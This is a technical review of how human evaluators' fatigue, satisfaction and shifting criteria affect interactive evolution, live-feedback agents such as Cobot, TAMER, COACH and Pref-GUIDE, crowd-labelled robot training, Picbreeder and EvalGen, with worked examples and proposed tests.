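With the ordinary algorithm, one of fifteen runs ended without a contradiction. Listeners contradicted themselves an average of 2.83 times per run, and the first contradiction came around the fourteenth comparison. That is early for serious fatigue, so the contradictions probably arose because the recordings differed only slightly. With the active method, thirteen of the fifteen runs ended without a contradiction, and listeners needed about half as many comparisons.

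The saving in work is plausible, though smaller than on the string problem. The improvement in consistency is harder to interpret, because people who make half as many comparisons have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Goldberg and colleagues also stopped the active runs when ties and cycles became more frequent, usually around the third generation. This sensibly spares listeners who can no longer hear a difference, but it also ends the session before many contradictions can accumulate. A fairer test would count contradictions after the same number of comparisons, among candidates that were equally hard to tell apart.

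*Efficient and reliable perceptual weight tuning for unit-selection text-to-speech synthesis* (Alías, Formiga and Llorá, 2011) reports that the active method produced more natural speech than earlier methods, including others that relied on listeners. The study used a small collection of recordings, but tuning the weights separately for every piece of speech was still too much work for people, so the program had to group similar pieces first.

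Consistent listeners didn't necessarily want the same thing. Formiga and Alías (2007) tried to solve this problem in *Extracting user preferences by GTM for aiGA weight tuning in unit selection*. In a doctoral thesis summarized in La Salle's *New thesis dissertation in speech synthesis* (2011), Formiga used a larger collection of 1.9 hours and added separate measures of how ambiguous the search was, whether one listener's choices were converging, and how far different listeners agreed. Formiga also looked for a compromise between their preferences. These measures are better than a single consistency score because a voice for the public has to please more than one listener.

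### Tired, or of a different opinion?

Goldberg and colleagues list fatigue and the consistency of an evaluator's criteria as separate problems. They say that criteria may drift during a run and that helping people keep them steady is important, but they designed the active method mainly to address fatigue and the lack of a fitness formula. The program can't use a cycle to determine whether the problem is fatigue or drift.

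Cycles also have other causes. Language models that compare answers don't get tired, yet *Taming the Judge* (2025) found conflicts of this kind at an average rate of 4.9%, and up to 6.7% for one model. A person's sincere preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose someone compares three cars two at a time and always picks the one that is better on at least two of speed, space and price. Car A is the fastest, then B, then C; B is the roomiest, then C, then A; and C is the cheapest, then A, then B. This person will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time.

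The number of cycles is also a weak measure of how alert the evaluator is. If an evaluator compares all three pairs of three candidates whose scores are one point apart, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a cycle about 13% of the time when the consistency parameter β is 1, and about 21% of the time when β falls to 0.5. Random guessing produces a cycle only 25% of the time. A rise in cycles late in a session may also just mean that the candidates have become more alike.

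The dates of the judgments could help distinguish fatigue from preference drift, though Goldberg and colleagues use them only to decide which judgment to delete. If an evaluator changed their criteria once but judged carefully throughout, every cycle would include judgments from both before and after the change. A tired evaluator should also produce cycles made up entirely of recent judgments, perhaps only minutes apart.

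A single cycle isn't enough for this test, because its judgments were made at different times and a change of mind between them could always explain it. A dozen cycles are more informative. If the three judgments in each cycle were equally likely to come from either half of the session, about a quarter of the cycles would lie entirely within one half. If the evaluator's preferences were consistent except for one change at the midpoint, none would. The real proportions depend on how often the program pairs old candidates with new ones, so it would be safer to simulate both explanations using the pairs the evaluator actually saw.

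If the person's taste has changed, the newer judgments should also have something in common. If the person keeps choosing roomy cars over sporty ones they used to prefer, a change of taste is more likely than a series of mistakes. Repeating a few of the old questions after a rest would help check this.

### How old preferences keep shaping the search

The method can miss a change of criteria because its formula influences which designs the evaluator sees next. Suppose an evaluator starts by choosing the sportier car in each pair. The formula then ranks sportier cars higher, and the second genetic algorithm searches for cars even sportier than those on the screen. By the next round, the evaluator wants a family car, but most of the new designs have two seats and a low roof.

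The user can only choose the roomier of two sports cars. This judgment doesn't contradict their earlier ones, so there is no cycle and the consistency score stays at 1. The formula may start to give some weight to space, but the earlier judgments in favor of sportiness still count unless a cycle leads the program to delete them.

Indirect wins give old judgments more weight. The winner of a knockout among 32 cars counts as beating the other 31, although it was compared with only five of them. A new car that beats this winner immediately gets credit for beating all 32. Even if the evaluator chose the new car for its larger trunk, most of its score comes from earlier comparisons based on sportiness.

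The same arithmetic can help the search recover if the right car appears. A van that lost in the first round could beat the current favorite and jump to the top, as D did in the example. This can happen only if the old candidates the program brings back in each new knockout include some that lost. If it brings back only past winners, the evaluator will mostly see the cars they used to like. Reserving a few places for early losers and random designs would require some extra comparisons, but the graph could then reflect a change in the evaluator's preferences.

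## Game agents trained by live human feedback

In interactive evolution, the program waits for the evaluator's answer before continuing, whereas an agent that learns from live feedback keeps acting while the evaluator praises, scolds or scores it. The evaluator's silence is hard to interpret because they may be tired, satisfied or no longer watching.

### Cobot's five months in a chat room

Cobot, a program in the text-based online community LambdaMOO, was one of the first agents to learn from live human feedback. According to *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), it spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public chat space that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as bringing up sports, introducing two people, remarking on how quiet the room was, or staying silent. Anyone present could reward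 or punish it with a typed command, or more weakly by hugging or spanking it.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 people gave feedback on 3,171 of them, or about one in twenty. Most of these people (218) gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more.

The program learned a separate policy for each person and blended the policies of the people in the room. This worked well for people with clear preferences. Evaluator M, who gave feedback 594 times, liked "roll calls," a word game in which people take turns agreeing with a statement, and M's policy chose them 99% of the time. Evaluator S preferred comments on the state of the room, and S's policy chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice among nine actions.

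Even so, Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. The total amount of feedback fell as well, so the decline wasn't simply due to more punishment. M and S both gave less feedback, although Cobot was now doing what they wanted when they were present. Isbell and colleagues conclude that satisfied people see no need to keep praising correct actions or to punish an occasional mistake. This is plausible for M and S, but someone who has responded to 594 actions may be bored as well as satisfied. For the community as a whole, part of the decline could also come from people who tried Cobot a few times and lost interest.

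Isbell and colleagues also believe that people's tastes changed, because new features in LambdaMOO often became irritating once the novelty wore off. They base this on their own experience of the community and call it difficult to quantify. They did find that some people's preferences depended on the situation. Evaluator O particularly disliked roll calls when there had already been several. Evaluator P followed Cobot to its usually empty home to train it there, and seemed to want different behavior than in the Living Room. Without a record of the circumstances, O's praise one day and punishment the next would look like preference drift, even if O had applied the same rule all along.

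### Making mistakes to get attention

If people stop giving feedback because they are satisfied, they should start again when the agent makes a few mistakes. *How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues, describes a Tetris experiment that comes close to testing this. University students pressed one key to praise the agent's latest move and another to criticize it.

The agent used TAMER, a method which assumes that the evaluator has a fixed rule for scoring each action in each situation. The agent learns to predict those scores and chooses the action with the highest predicted score. Unlike most reinforcement learning, TAMER doesn't add up expected future rewards, because a person who praises a move has already considered where it will lead.

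For one group of students, the agent chose moves it rated as worse whenever the student gave feedback less often. For a second group, it made such moves on a schedule copied from someone else's session, regardless of how often the student gave feedback. For a third, it always chose the move it rated best.

The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at students whose agents had learned to play well, since a deliberate mistake is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly. Among these, the ten students whose agents reacted to silence gave somewhat more feedback than the sixteen whose agents never made deliberate mistakes, but the difference was marginally significant. This is weak evidence that some of the silence came from satisfaction. The mistakes failed as a remedy, because across the full groups, the agents that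 made them learned to play significantly worse.

### Praise depends on what the agent already does

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, also point out that either fatigue or satisfaction could explain why feedback fades. They designed an experiment so short that fatigue could hardly matter. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, they moved a slider between −50 and 50, labeled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

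Each worker watched three walks. In the first two, the dog crossed the green squares, took a detour around them, or took the shortest safe route. In the third, every dog took the detour. The table shows the average score for the first step of that third walk.

| What the dog did in the first two walks | Average score for the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
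| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

The difference between the last two rows was not significant. The workers praised the step if it improved on what they had come to expect from the dog and punished it otherwise, so their reference point moved. Their expectations came partly from the instructions, which told them in advance whether their dog was "bad," "alright" or "good." All three groups probably still wanted the shortest safe route, so this isn't preference drift.

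MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with a formula from reinforcement learning called the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s, and V is the average value of what the agent currently does in that situation. Suppose a dog at a fork can go left, which is worth 10, or right, which is worth 4. If it goes left half the time, V is 7, so going left scores 3 and going right scores −3. If it goes left 90% of the time, V is 9.4, so going left scores 0.6 and going right scores −5.4. Once the dog always goes left, the praise for going left falls to zero, even if the evaluator isn't tired.

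The formula explains why praise fades, but it only partly fits the experiment. Under the formula, workers whose dog had taken the detour all along should have scored it at about zero the third time, but they gave it −18.3. Perhaps they were also comparing the detour with the route they wanted, or had lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi discuss declining feedback under the heading of fatigue, with Cobot as an example, but they note in the same passage that feedback depends on the agent's behavior. Designers who accept the fatigue label may schedule more breaks for people who are giving less feedback because the agent already behaves as they want.

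### How an agent unlearns a correct behavior

A learner that treats feedback as a fixed reward can abandon correct behavior when praise fades. For example, suppose a robot has learned to stay still when it sees a ball. Its program estimates that staying will earn 4 points and moving forward 1.5, and after each step it adjusts the estimate for the chosen action halfway toward the latest score. The evaluator is satisfied and stops responding, which the program records as a score of 0. The estimate for staying falls to 2 after one silent step and to 1 after two. The robot then moves forward, although nobody objected to its staying.

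A program that ignores silence avoids this problem, but weak praise can still discourage the behavior it was meant to reinforce. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a physical robot to stay when it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, and they gave it a single reward. That reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted score for staying below the score for moving, and the robot drove forward. A tired evaluator who presses the button once instead of five times could have the same effect.

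MacGlashan and colleagues' method, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses feedback to change the policy directly. Praise makes recent actions more likely, criticism makes them less likely, and silence changes nothing. Even faint praise for staying therefore makes staying more likely. One of the researchers used COACH to teach the robot five behaviors in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot tended to forget earlier lessons and failed to learn the two behaviors that built on simpler ones. The comparison favors COACH somewhat, because the researcher deliberately used the training strategies it was designed for.

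If a tired evaluator stops responding during a long session, a COACH agent keeps its remaining faults but doesn't lose what it has learned. Wrong or careless responses can still mislead it. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH could also perform poorly with three types of careful feedback, including the relative kind that the advantage function describes. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

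### Fifty evaluators and three games

A newer system, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), avoids gaps in feedback by collecting a score at every step. Fifty adults with no special training watched an agent learn and moved a mouse up and down a window to show how well it was doing. The agent played three games. It bowled, searched a maze for treasure while seeing only the parts it had already explored, and chased another character through a maze.

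The program converts the mouse position into a score between −1 and 1 and adds it to the game's own reward. It also shifts the scores back in time, by two seconds in bowling and one second in the mazes, to allow for human reaction time. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the evaluator's scores so that it can supply them after the evaluator leaves. Like TAMER, the method assumes that the same action in the same situation always deserves the same score.

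Human feedback raised the agents' success rate by up to 30% over the same learning method without it. The benefit varied with the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone short tests of skills such as mental rotation beforehand and report that people with higher scores trained better agents. (The correlation they print, 7.522, must be an error, since a correlation can't exceed 1.)

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalyzed the recordings, which contain five minutes of feedback per person for bowling and ten for each maze game. They suspected that people change their standards as the agent improves, for example by praising it for exploring at first and later expecting it to head for the treasure. To check, they used an image-recognition network to map short clips of play, with similar clips close together, and colored each clip by its score. If people scored consistently, neighboring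 clips would have had similar colors. Most of the 50 evaluators showed no such pattern, though the inconsistency was less obvious in bowling.

Ji and Chen also compared individual clips from one evaluator. For each game, they picked eight clips and matched each with the most similar clip at least 100 time steps (roughly 50 seconds) away. Many of these pairs looked nearly identical but had very different scores.

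This shows that the scores don't reliably reflect what is on the screen, but it doesn't prove that evaluators' standards shifted. Ji and Chen don't report whether the later clip in a pair usually got the lower score, as it should if people became stricter. Some of the variation may arise because the clips contain only three images and leave out what the agent did earlier. An evaluator who has just watched the agent circle the same corner four times could reasonably score the fifth circle lower. Reaction time may also contribute, because everyone got the same correction for it, so a slower person's score would be attached to the wrong moment.

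### Turning scores into local comparisons

Ji and Chen's remedy, Pref-GUIDE, assumes that a person's standard hardly changes within five seconds. It has two versions. The first, called Individual, works with one evaluator's scores:

1. The program takes ten consecutive scored clips, which cover about five seconds, and compares each with the other nine. This gives 45 pairs. It then moves the window along the recording and repeats the process.
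2. In each pair, the clip with the higher score counts as the preferred one. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the program records no preference.
3. It fits a reward model to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula.

The method resembles plain interactive evolution, where ratings matter only within a generation. Evaluators don't have to compare clips directly, unlike a crowd judging recorded behavior offline.

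Suppose that early in a session an evaluator gives the agent 0.6 for exploring and 0.2 for standing still, then becomes stricter and gives 0.1 and −0.3 for the same behaviors. A model trained on the raw scores learns that standing still early in the session was better than exploring later. Comparisons between scores given around the same time favor exploring in both cases, so the stricter standard doesn't change which behavior is preferred.

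A real change of mind is still a problem, because the method gives old and new comparisons equal weight.

The program can also record lapses of attention as ties. If the evaluator's hand rests on the mouse while they think about something else, the score stays the same, and the Bradley-Terry formula then pushes the scores of those clips together as if the evaluator had judged them equally good. Discarding windows where the mouse hardly moves would avoid this, but would also discard some genuine ties.

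The second version, Voting, reduces the influence of any one person. Each of the 50 reward models votes on every pair, and the program averages the votes. If 30 models score clip A higher, 10 score clip B higher and 10 score them about the same, A gets (30 + 5) / 50, or 0.7. A final reward model learns from these averages, so it reflects how strongly the group agreed.

### Did it work better than the raw scores?

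After the human feedback ended, the agents trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in each maze game, using only the learned rewards. The table compares the two versions of Pref-GUIDE with GUIDE, which learned from the raw scores. The "top 15" are the people who scored highest on the cognitive tests.

| Version | Top 15 evaluators | All 50 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Better than GUIDE in all three games | Slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game |
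| Voting | Best result | Best result |

In both maze games, Voting did better than a detailed reward that experts wrote by hand. Ji and Chen averaged each result over five runs.

A further test with the top 15 provides the most useful evidence about changing standards. When Ji and Chen removed the five-second windows and compared clips from any time in the session, the agents did noticeably worse. This supports the view that scores from different times aren't comparable, whatever the reason. Removing the rule for ties also hurt performance, so small differences between scores were often noise.

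The success of Voting is weaker evidence about change over time, because the method also combines the knowledge of 50 people. The 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the group and cast 29% to 30% of the winning votes, so the method does not work by finding the best evaluators. Ji and Chen think averaging cancels individual errors while preserving what people agree on. Averaging would also preserve any bias most of them shared, such as growing impatience toward the end.

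### Tired, satisfied or stricter?

None of these studies demonstrates fatigue. Only the dog experiment isolates one cause, a moving reference point, and its workers had too little to do to get tired. Satisfaction seems the best explanation for M and S giving less and less feedback, but Cobot's records can't rule out boredom. In Pref-GUIDE, a stricter standard, wandering attention and slow reactions could all produce different scores for similar clips. Participants were to expect about 30 minutes for all three games, according to the instructions in *CREW* (2024), which describes the software behind these experiments. Attention can wander in that time, but such short sessions are weak evidence about a full day of judging.

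The existing recordings could narrow this down. If people became stricter, they should give similar clips steadily lower scores as the session goes on. If they became less attentive, their scores should become more erratic, even for similar clips only a few seconds apart, or they should leave the mouse still for longer.

New experiments could add hidden repeats, by replaying a few early clips at the end of the session and again after a break.

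## Simulated walking robots trained from crowd comparisons

Evaluators who score an agent live have to react within seconds. For simulated robots, researchers more often have people compare recorded clips, so many people can judge the same pair at their own pace. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected about 280,000 of these judgments from 2,033 people over ten rounds. During those rounds, robots trained on people's judgments did about as well as robots trained on a computer's perfect judgments, but afterward they fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues didn't test for fatigue, and other explanations fit the results better than evaluators becoming tired or careless.

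### Evaluators made of code

As in interactive evolution, researchers usually test their methods on simulated evaluators. Most preference research in robotics replaces people with an "oracle" to save money, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). The oracle is a program that adds up the benchmark's own reward over each clip and picks the one with the higher total.

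In their B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues tested the oracle alongside five flawed evaluators. The flaws of the first four are random choices, wrong answers, skips and ties. The fifth is shortsighted and gives each step of a clip 10% less weight than the next, so the first step of a 50-step clip has less than 1% of the last step's weight.

Two leading algorithms handled skips and ties fairly well but often did poorly when the evaluator gave wrong answers. On the hard task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, ties and skips even worked better than the oracle's answers. One possible reason is that a tie pulls the scores of two similar clips together, while a forced choice pushes them apart, however small the difference.

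In B-Pref, the thresholds for skips and ties rise as the robot improves:

threshold = 0.1 × average return of the current policy × (clip length ÷ episode length)

The return is the total reward in an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. Suppose clips last 50 steps and episodes last 1,000. When the average return is 200, the evaluator calls two clips equal if their rewards differ by less than 1 point. When the average return reaches 800, the threshold is 4 points, so a pair that differs by 3 points counts as a tie. Someone reading a log of the answers could easily mistake such ties for a sign of boredom.

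B-Pref leaves out fatigue, practice and preference drift, because its simulated evaluators have the same error rate on the first comparison and the thousandth, and the underlying reward never changes. It also has no evaluator who habitually clicks on the left. Lee and colleagues tried asking more of the questions early or late in training and found little difference, but they used the oracle, whose answers are equally good at any time. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses B-Pref's five simulated evaluator faults, picking one at random for each label, which spreads the errors evenly over the session.

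### Ten rounds, fifty evaluators per pair

Metcalf and colleagues compared the oracle with real people on three tasks, in which a simulated two-legged figure had to learn to stand, walk or run. For each task, they trained one policy on people's comparisons, one on the oracle's and one directly on the benchmark's reward.

Training lasted 500,000 steps, but all the judging took place in the first 190,000. The first round came at step 10,000 and the others followed every 20,000 steps. Each round worked like this:

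1. From randomly drawn pairs, the program selected the 200 on which several reward models disagreed most.
2. Fifty people judged each pair. They could choose either clip, call them equal or answer "cannot tell."
3. The majority answer became the label. Metcalf and colleagues discarded pairs for which the majority couldn't tell, which never removed more than 27 of the 200.
4. The reward model learned from 100 of the remaining pairs, and the policy then trained on the updated reward.

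The table shows normalized returns, where 1 means the policy earned as much of the benchmark's reward as the policy trained directly on that reward.

| Stage | Source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to step 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
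| Average from 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison because people and the oracle judged the same clips of nearly random movement. From the second round on, each policy produced its own clips. In the first round, people's labels worked better than the oracle's on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the difference to ties, which people often gave and the oracle never did. This fits the B-Pref result for the four-legged robot.

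### Why the gap opened after the judging had stopped

The human-trained policies fell behind during a period when nobody was judging clips. The reward model was no longer changing, but the policies were still being trained to score highly on it. Metcalf and colleagues think people could no longer tell which clip was better once both were close to the target behavior. The reward model would then have learned too little about the difference between good and excellent movement, which would have mattered only once the policy was good enough. But the reward model had learned from all ten rounds, so this weakness didn't necessarily come from the last ones.

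Other results only partly fit this explanation. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two evaluators, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. It should have fallen if people were increasingly unable to tell the clips apart. Metcalf and colleagues say in one part of the paper that the task became harder and in another that it became easier. Both could be true if most late pairs contained one obviously better clip and a few important pairs were very close.

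The explanation works best for walking, where people's labels matched the oracle's less often in the last two rounds. It works worst for standing, which had by far the largest gap. For standing, ties kept getting rarer, and people's labels matched the oracle's slightly more often toward the end.

For standing, people may have wanted something different from what the benchmark rewards. Metcalf and colleagues scored every policy with the same reward that produced the oracle's answers, so any difference between people's criteria and that reward lowers the human-trained policy's score. The "walk" that people taught the figure was a run, with both feet leaving the ground. If most evaluators share a criterion that the benchmark lacks, they will agree with each other while the policy's score stays low.

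Later studies also suggest that people's criteria differ from the benchmark's. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to clips with similar benchmark rewards, although training on their ratings worked nearly as well as training on simulated ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared human and scripted labels on fixed sets of recordings. Training on human labels scored 91 on one walking data set, compared with 108 for scripted labels, but human labels did slightly better on a hopping data set. The recordings didn't change during training, so human and scripted labels can apparently lead to different results even without a long labeling campaign or behavior that improves along the way.

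Metcalf and colleagues also tried training only on the 100 pairs with the most agreement. The returns were 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running, compared with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for randomly chosen pairs. Training on the pairs with the least agreement gave the lowest returns on every task, so agreement has some value, but selecting for high agreement improved only running, and only slightly, while making walking much worse. This test used only the first round, so it doesn't show whether filtering would have improved the late labels.

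### Close pairs are hard even for rested people

Newer experiments better support the idea that similar behavior is hard to judge. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) asked five people to compare 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot. The evaluators chose the video in which the robot's height and tilt were closer to those in a reference video, or answered "can't decide." They answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time for the most similar pairs and never for the most different ones. Each person saw the pairs in a random order, so fatigue can't explain the difference.

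When the evaluators chose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on close pairs. If they had been forced to guess whenever they were undecided, their accuracy on the closest pairs would have dropped to a little over 60%. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) asked its five volunteers to avoid ties across 400 comparisons, which probably led them to guess on some pairs and added noise. It also showed them each clip's benchmark reward, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would prefer without seeing it.

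The way a program chooses pairs can make the problem worse. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) judged clips of a walking figure themselves. Their answers matched the benchmark 67% of the time when the program picked the pairs its reward models disagreed on most, as in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment. When the program favored pairs it predicted people could tell apart, their answers matched 87% of the time, and the average return rose from 266 to 421. These figures come from three runs with 100 answers each. The judges also followed instructions based on the benchmark's reward, so other people would probably match it less often.

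Choosing only the clearest pairs can also make training less effective. With a simulated evaluator, it lowered the success rate on a dial-turning task from 78% to 61%, probably because the selected pairs were too similar. The same problem may explain why Metcalf and colleagues gained so little from pairs with high agreement. Kadokawa and colleagues instead create more varied pairs by training a new policy from scratch after each update and comparing it with earlier ones. In simulations, this still worked when the evaluator needed large differences, while the usual method of comparing clips from a single policy failed to learn the target behavior within 2,000 questions.

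A robot's skill can also affect people's standards. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place colored shapes in matching holes. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and 75% for the others. People withheld necessary corrections from the less competent arm and made more unnecessary ones to the better arm. Everyone supervised the same number of attempts, so judging for longer can't explain this difference. The result suggests that someone training a robot could become stricter as it improves, though the experiment compared different people and neither arm learned.

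### How to separate tired evaluators from hard comparisons

Metcalf and colleagues' evaluators made an average of 138 judgments each and could stop whenever they liked. At seven seconds per answer, the average in Kadokawa and colleagues' experiment, 138 judgments would take about 16 minutes. The busiest person made 1,897, which would take almost four hours, though not necessarily in one sitting. So most of the evaluators probably weren't very tired, but a few may have been.

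The majority vote also gives some protection. If fifty people judge a pair independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority picks the better clip about 90% of the time. At 55%, that falls to about 70%. Occasional mistakes by tired people would matter little on clear pairs and more on close ones. As with Pref-GUIDE's votes, voting would not remove a bias that the evaluators share.

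The existing answers could provide a first test of fatigue if the records include their order. Fifty people judged each pair, some near the start of their work and others after hundreds of judgments. Comparing early and late answers to the same pair would hold its difficulty constant. The people who kept going may have been more careful from the beginning, so the analysis would also have to compare each person's later performance with their earlier performance.

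A new experiment could save the clips from all ten rounds and show early and late pairs in random order to both fresh evaluators and people who have already judged for hours. The figures below, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula, estimate how often evaluators would choose the better clip if the typical difference in score were 2 for early pairs and 0.5 for late ones.

| Evaluator | Early pair | Late pair |
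|---|---|---|
| Fresh (β = 1) | 88% | 62% |
| Tired (β = 0.5) | 73% | 56% |

Fatigue lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points on the early pairs but only 6 on the late ones, where even fresh evaluators are often guessing. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the larger drop would take about 100 judgments per group, and detecting the smaller one about 1,000. Mixing fairly easy old pairs into late rounds therefore takes far fewer judgments to detect fatigue than studying the late pairs alone. Fixed items reused this way are called anchor items. They shouldn't be too easy, because even a tired evaluator would get very easy ones right.

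Robotics researchers have rarely run tests like this. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tried to measure fatigue in reinforcement learning, and recent studies are mostly small. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 robot studies, half of which had fewer than 25 participants. *CRED* (2026), a study of robot preferences, tested only three conditions to avoid tiring its 25 participants. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it gives no information about longer sessions.

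The most direct test for Metcalf and colleagues' robots would be to have fresh evaluators relabel the late pairs and then retrain the policies. If the standing robot still stalled at about 0.61, evaluator fatigue in the late rounds would be an unlikely cause. If it came close to the oracle's 0.96, the original late labels would be the cause, and the old pairs could help show whether fatigue had made those labels worse.

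## Criteria that change as people see more outputs: Picbreeder and EvalGen

In the robot experiments, the benchmark's reward stayed the same throughout, so researchers could count any departure from it as an error. Someone designing an image or a new kind of chatbot answer has no such reference. They may not know what they want until they have seen some attempts, and their later judgments may be better than their earlier ones. This can happen on Picbreeder, a website for breeding images, and in EvalGen, a tool for checking the outputs of language models.

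### A relay of image breeders

Picbreeder uses interactive evolution with fifteen images in each generation. A small network of mathematical functions draws each image by calculating the brightness of every point from its position. Mutations alter the network's connections and sometimes add new ones, so later images can be more complex than early ones.

In *Picbreeder*, people publish an image when they are satisfied with it, and anyone can then continue breeding from it. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) call this branching, and they designed it to overcome fatigue. In their example, breeding an appealing image from a random start took 40 generations. Someone who started from a published landscape needed only 14 generations to make a new one, because the shoreline and skyline were already there.

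By 2011, Picbreeder users had published more than 7,000 images over 140,000 generations. That is about twenty generations per image, roughly as long as one person usually lasts in interactive evolution. A lineage can go on for much longer because each person starts where someone else stopped. Stanley writes in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years the site had almost 10,000 images and more than 1,000 participants. Most visitors never took much interest in breeding images, so the collection mainly reflects the tastes of a dedicated minority.

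The relay also avoids averaging people's tastes. The Living Image Project, an earlier website, had visitors vote on one shared population, with 300 votes per generation. It completed only 25 generations in 14 months, from 8,346 votes. On Picbreeder, the original image remains available when someone branches from it, so people who disagree can each take their own branch, and someone who sets out to breed an insect can change direction when something more interesting appears.

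### Breeding the same images on purpose

*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) tested whether Picbreeder's software could find six of its images again if each image was the goal from the start. A program replaced the human evaluators and scored each candidate by how closely its pixels, and the contrast between neighboring pixels, matched the target. Woolley and Stanley ran 20 searches per image for up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

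| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful searches out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

People found the skull after looking at about 1,100 images, while each failed search scored 4.5 million. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish. People chose them because they were appealing, but a program selecting for similarity to a skull would have rejected them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would only have made that rejection more certain. Even the successful searches built the image piece by piece, so the crescent needed about 26 connections instead of the original seven.

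The experiment supports the idea that a criterion suited to the end of a search can be a poor guide at the beginning. It is weaker evidence against holding criteria constant, because Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after people had discovered them, and the skull had turned up only once among thousands of images. Picbreeder is good at producing interesting images but not a particular one, and Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch.

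The experiment also changed two things at once by fixing the target and replacing people with a formula. A person trying to breed a skull might have recognized a symmetrical dish as a promising start. It is also unclear how much the original evaluators' criteria changed. Each may have had a constant criterion, "something interesting", that many images can meet.

Training an AI system usually involves broad criteria of this kind. Many different answers can be accurate and polite, and a language model that already writes fluently will often produce some that are partly right, so training has something to reward from the start. But while it does no harm if a Picbreeder user looking for an insect ends up with a landscape, a company training a medical chatbot can't accept whatever interesting behavior emerges. The Picbreeder results support letting criteria change while people are exploring, but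 they give little reason to relax a safety requirement.

### Nine developers and a moving definition

Even people with a definite task may be unable to state their criteria in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), when they tested EvalGen, which helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. A language model suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one, as code or as instructions for another model. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs thumbs up or down until they press a button labeled "I'm Tired." EvalGen then selects the checks that best match the grades.

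Nine developers had up to 40 minutes to try EvalGen. Most worked on a task in which a language model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Five developers wanted to add criteria after noticing new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, had rejected any answer with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they decided that only most of the entities had to be proper nouns. Another developer began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike."

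Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". Fatigue is unlikely to explain much of it, because some developers stopped after ten grades and the others graded for no more than about ten minutes at a time.

One developer twice gave a thumbs down to an output they didn't consider bad, because they wanted to be consistent with their earlier grades. They would have looked reliable on a test with hidden repeats, even though their grades no longer reflected their opinion. High self-consistency can therefore come from applying a rule the evaluator no longer believes in.

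Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled after another hour or two, because the developers were adapting them to the outputs they saw. A new prompt or an updated model would produce different outputs and give developers new reasons to change their criteria. The paper compares this to teachers revising a grading rubric as they discover which mistakes students make. The argument is convincing for a product that keeps changing. With a fixed set of 100 outputs, developers should eventually stop finding new kinds of failure, but the sessions were too short to show whether this happens.

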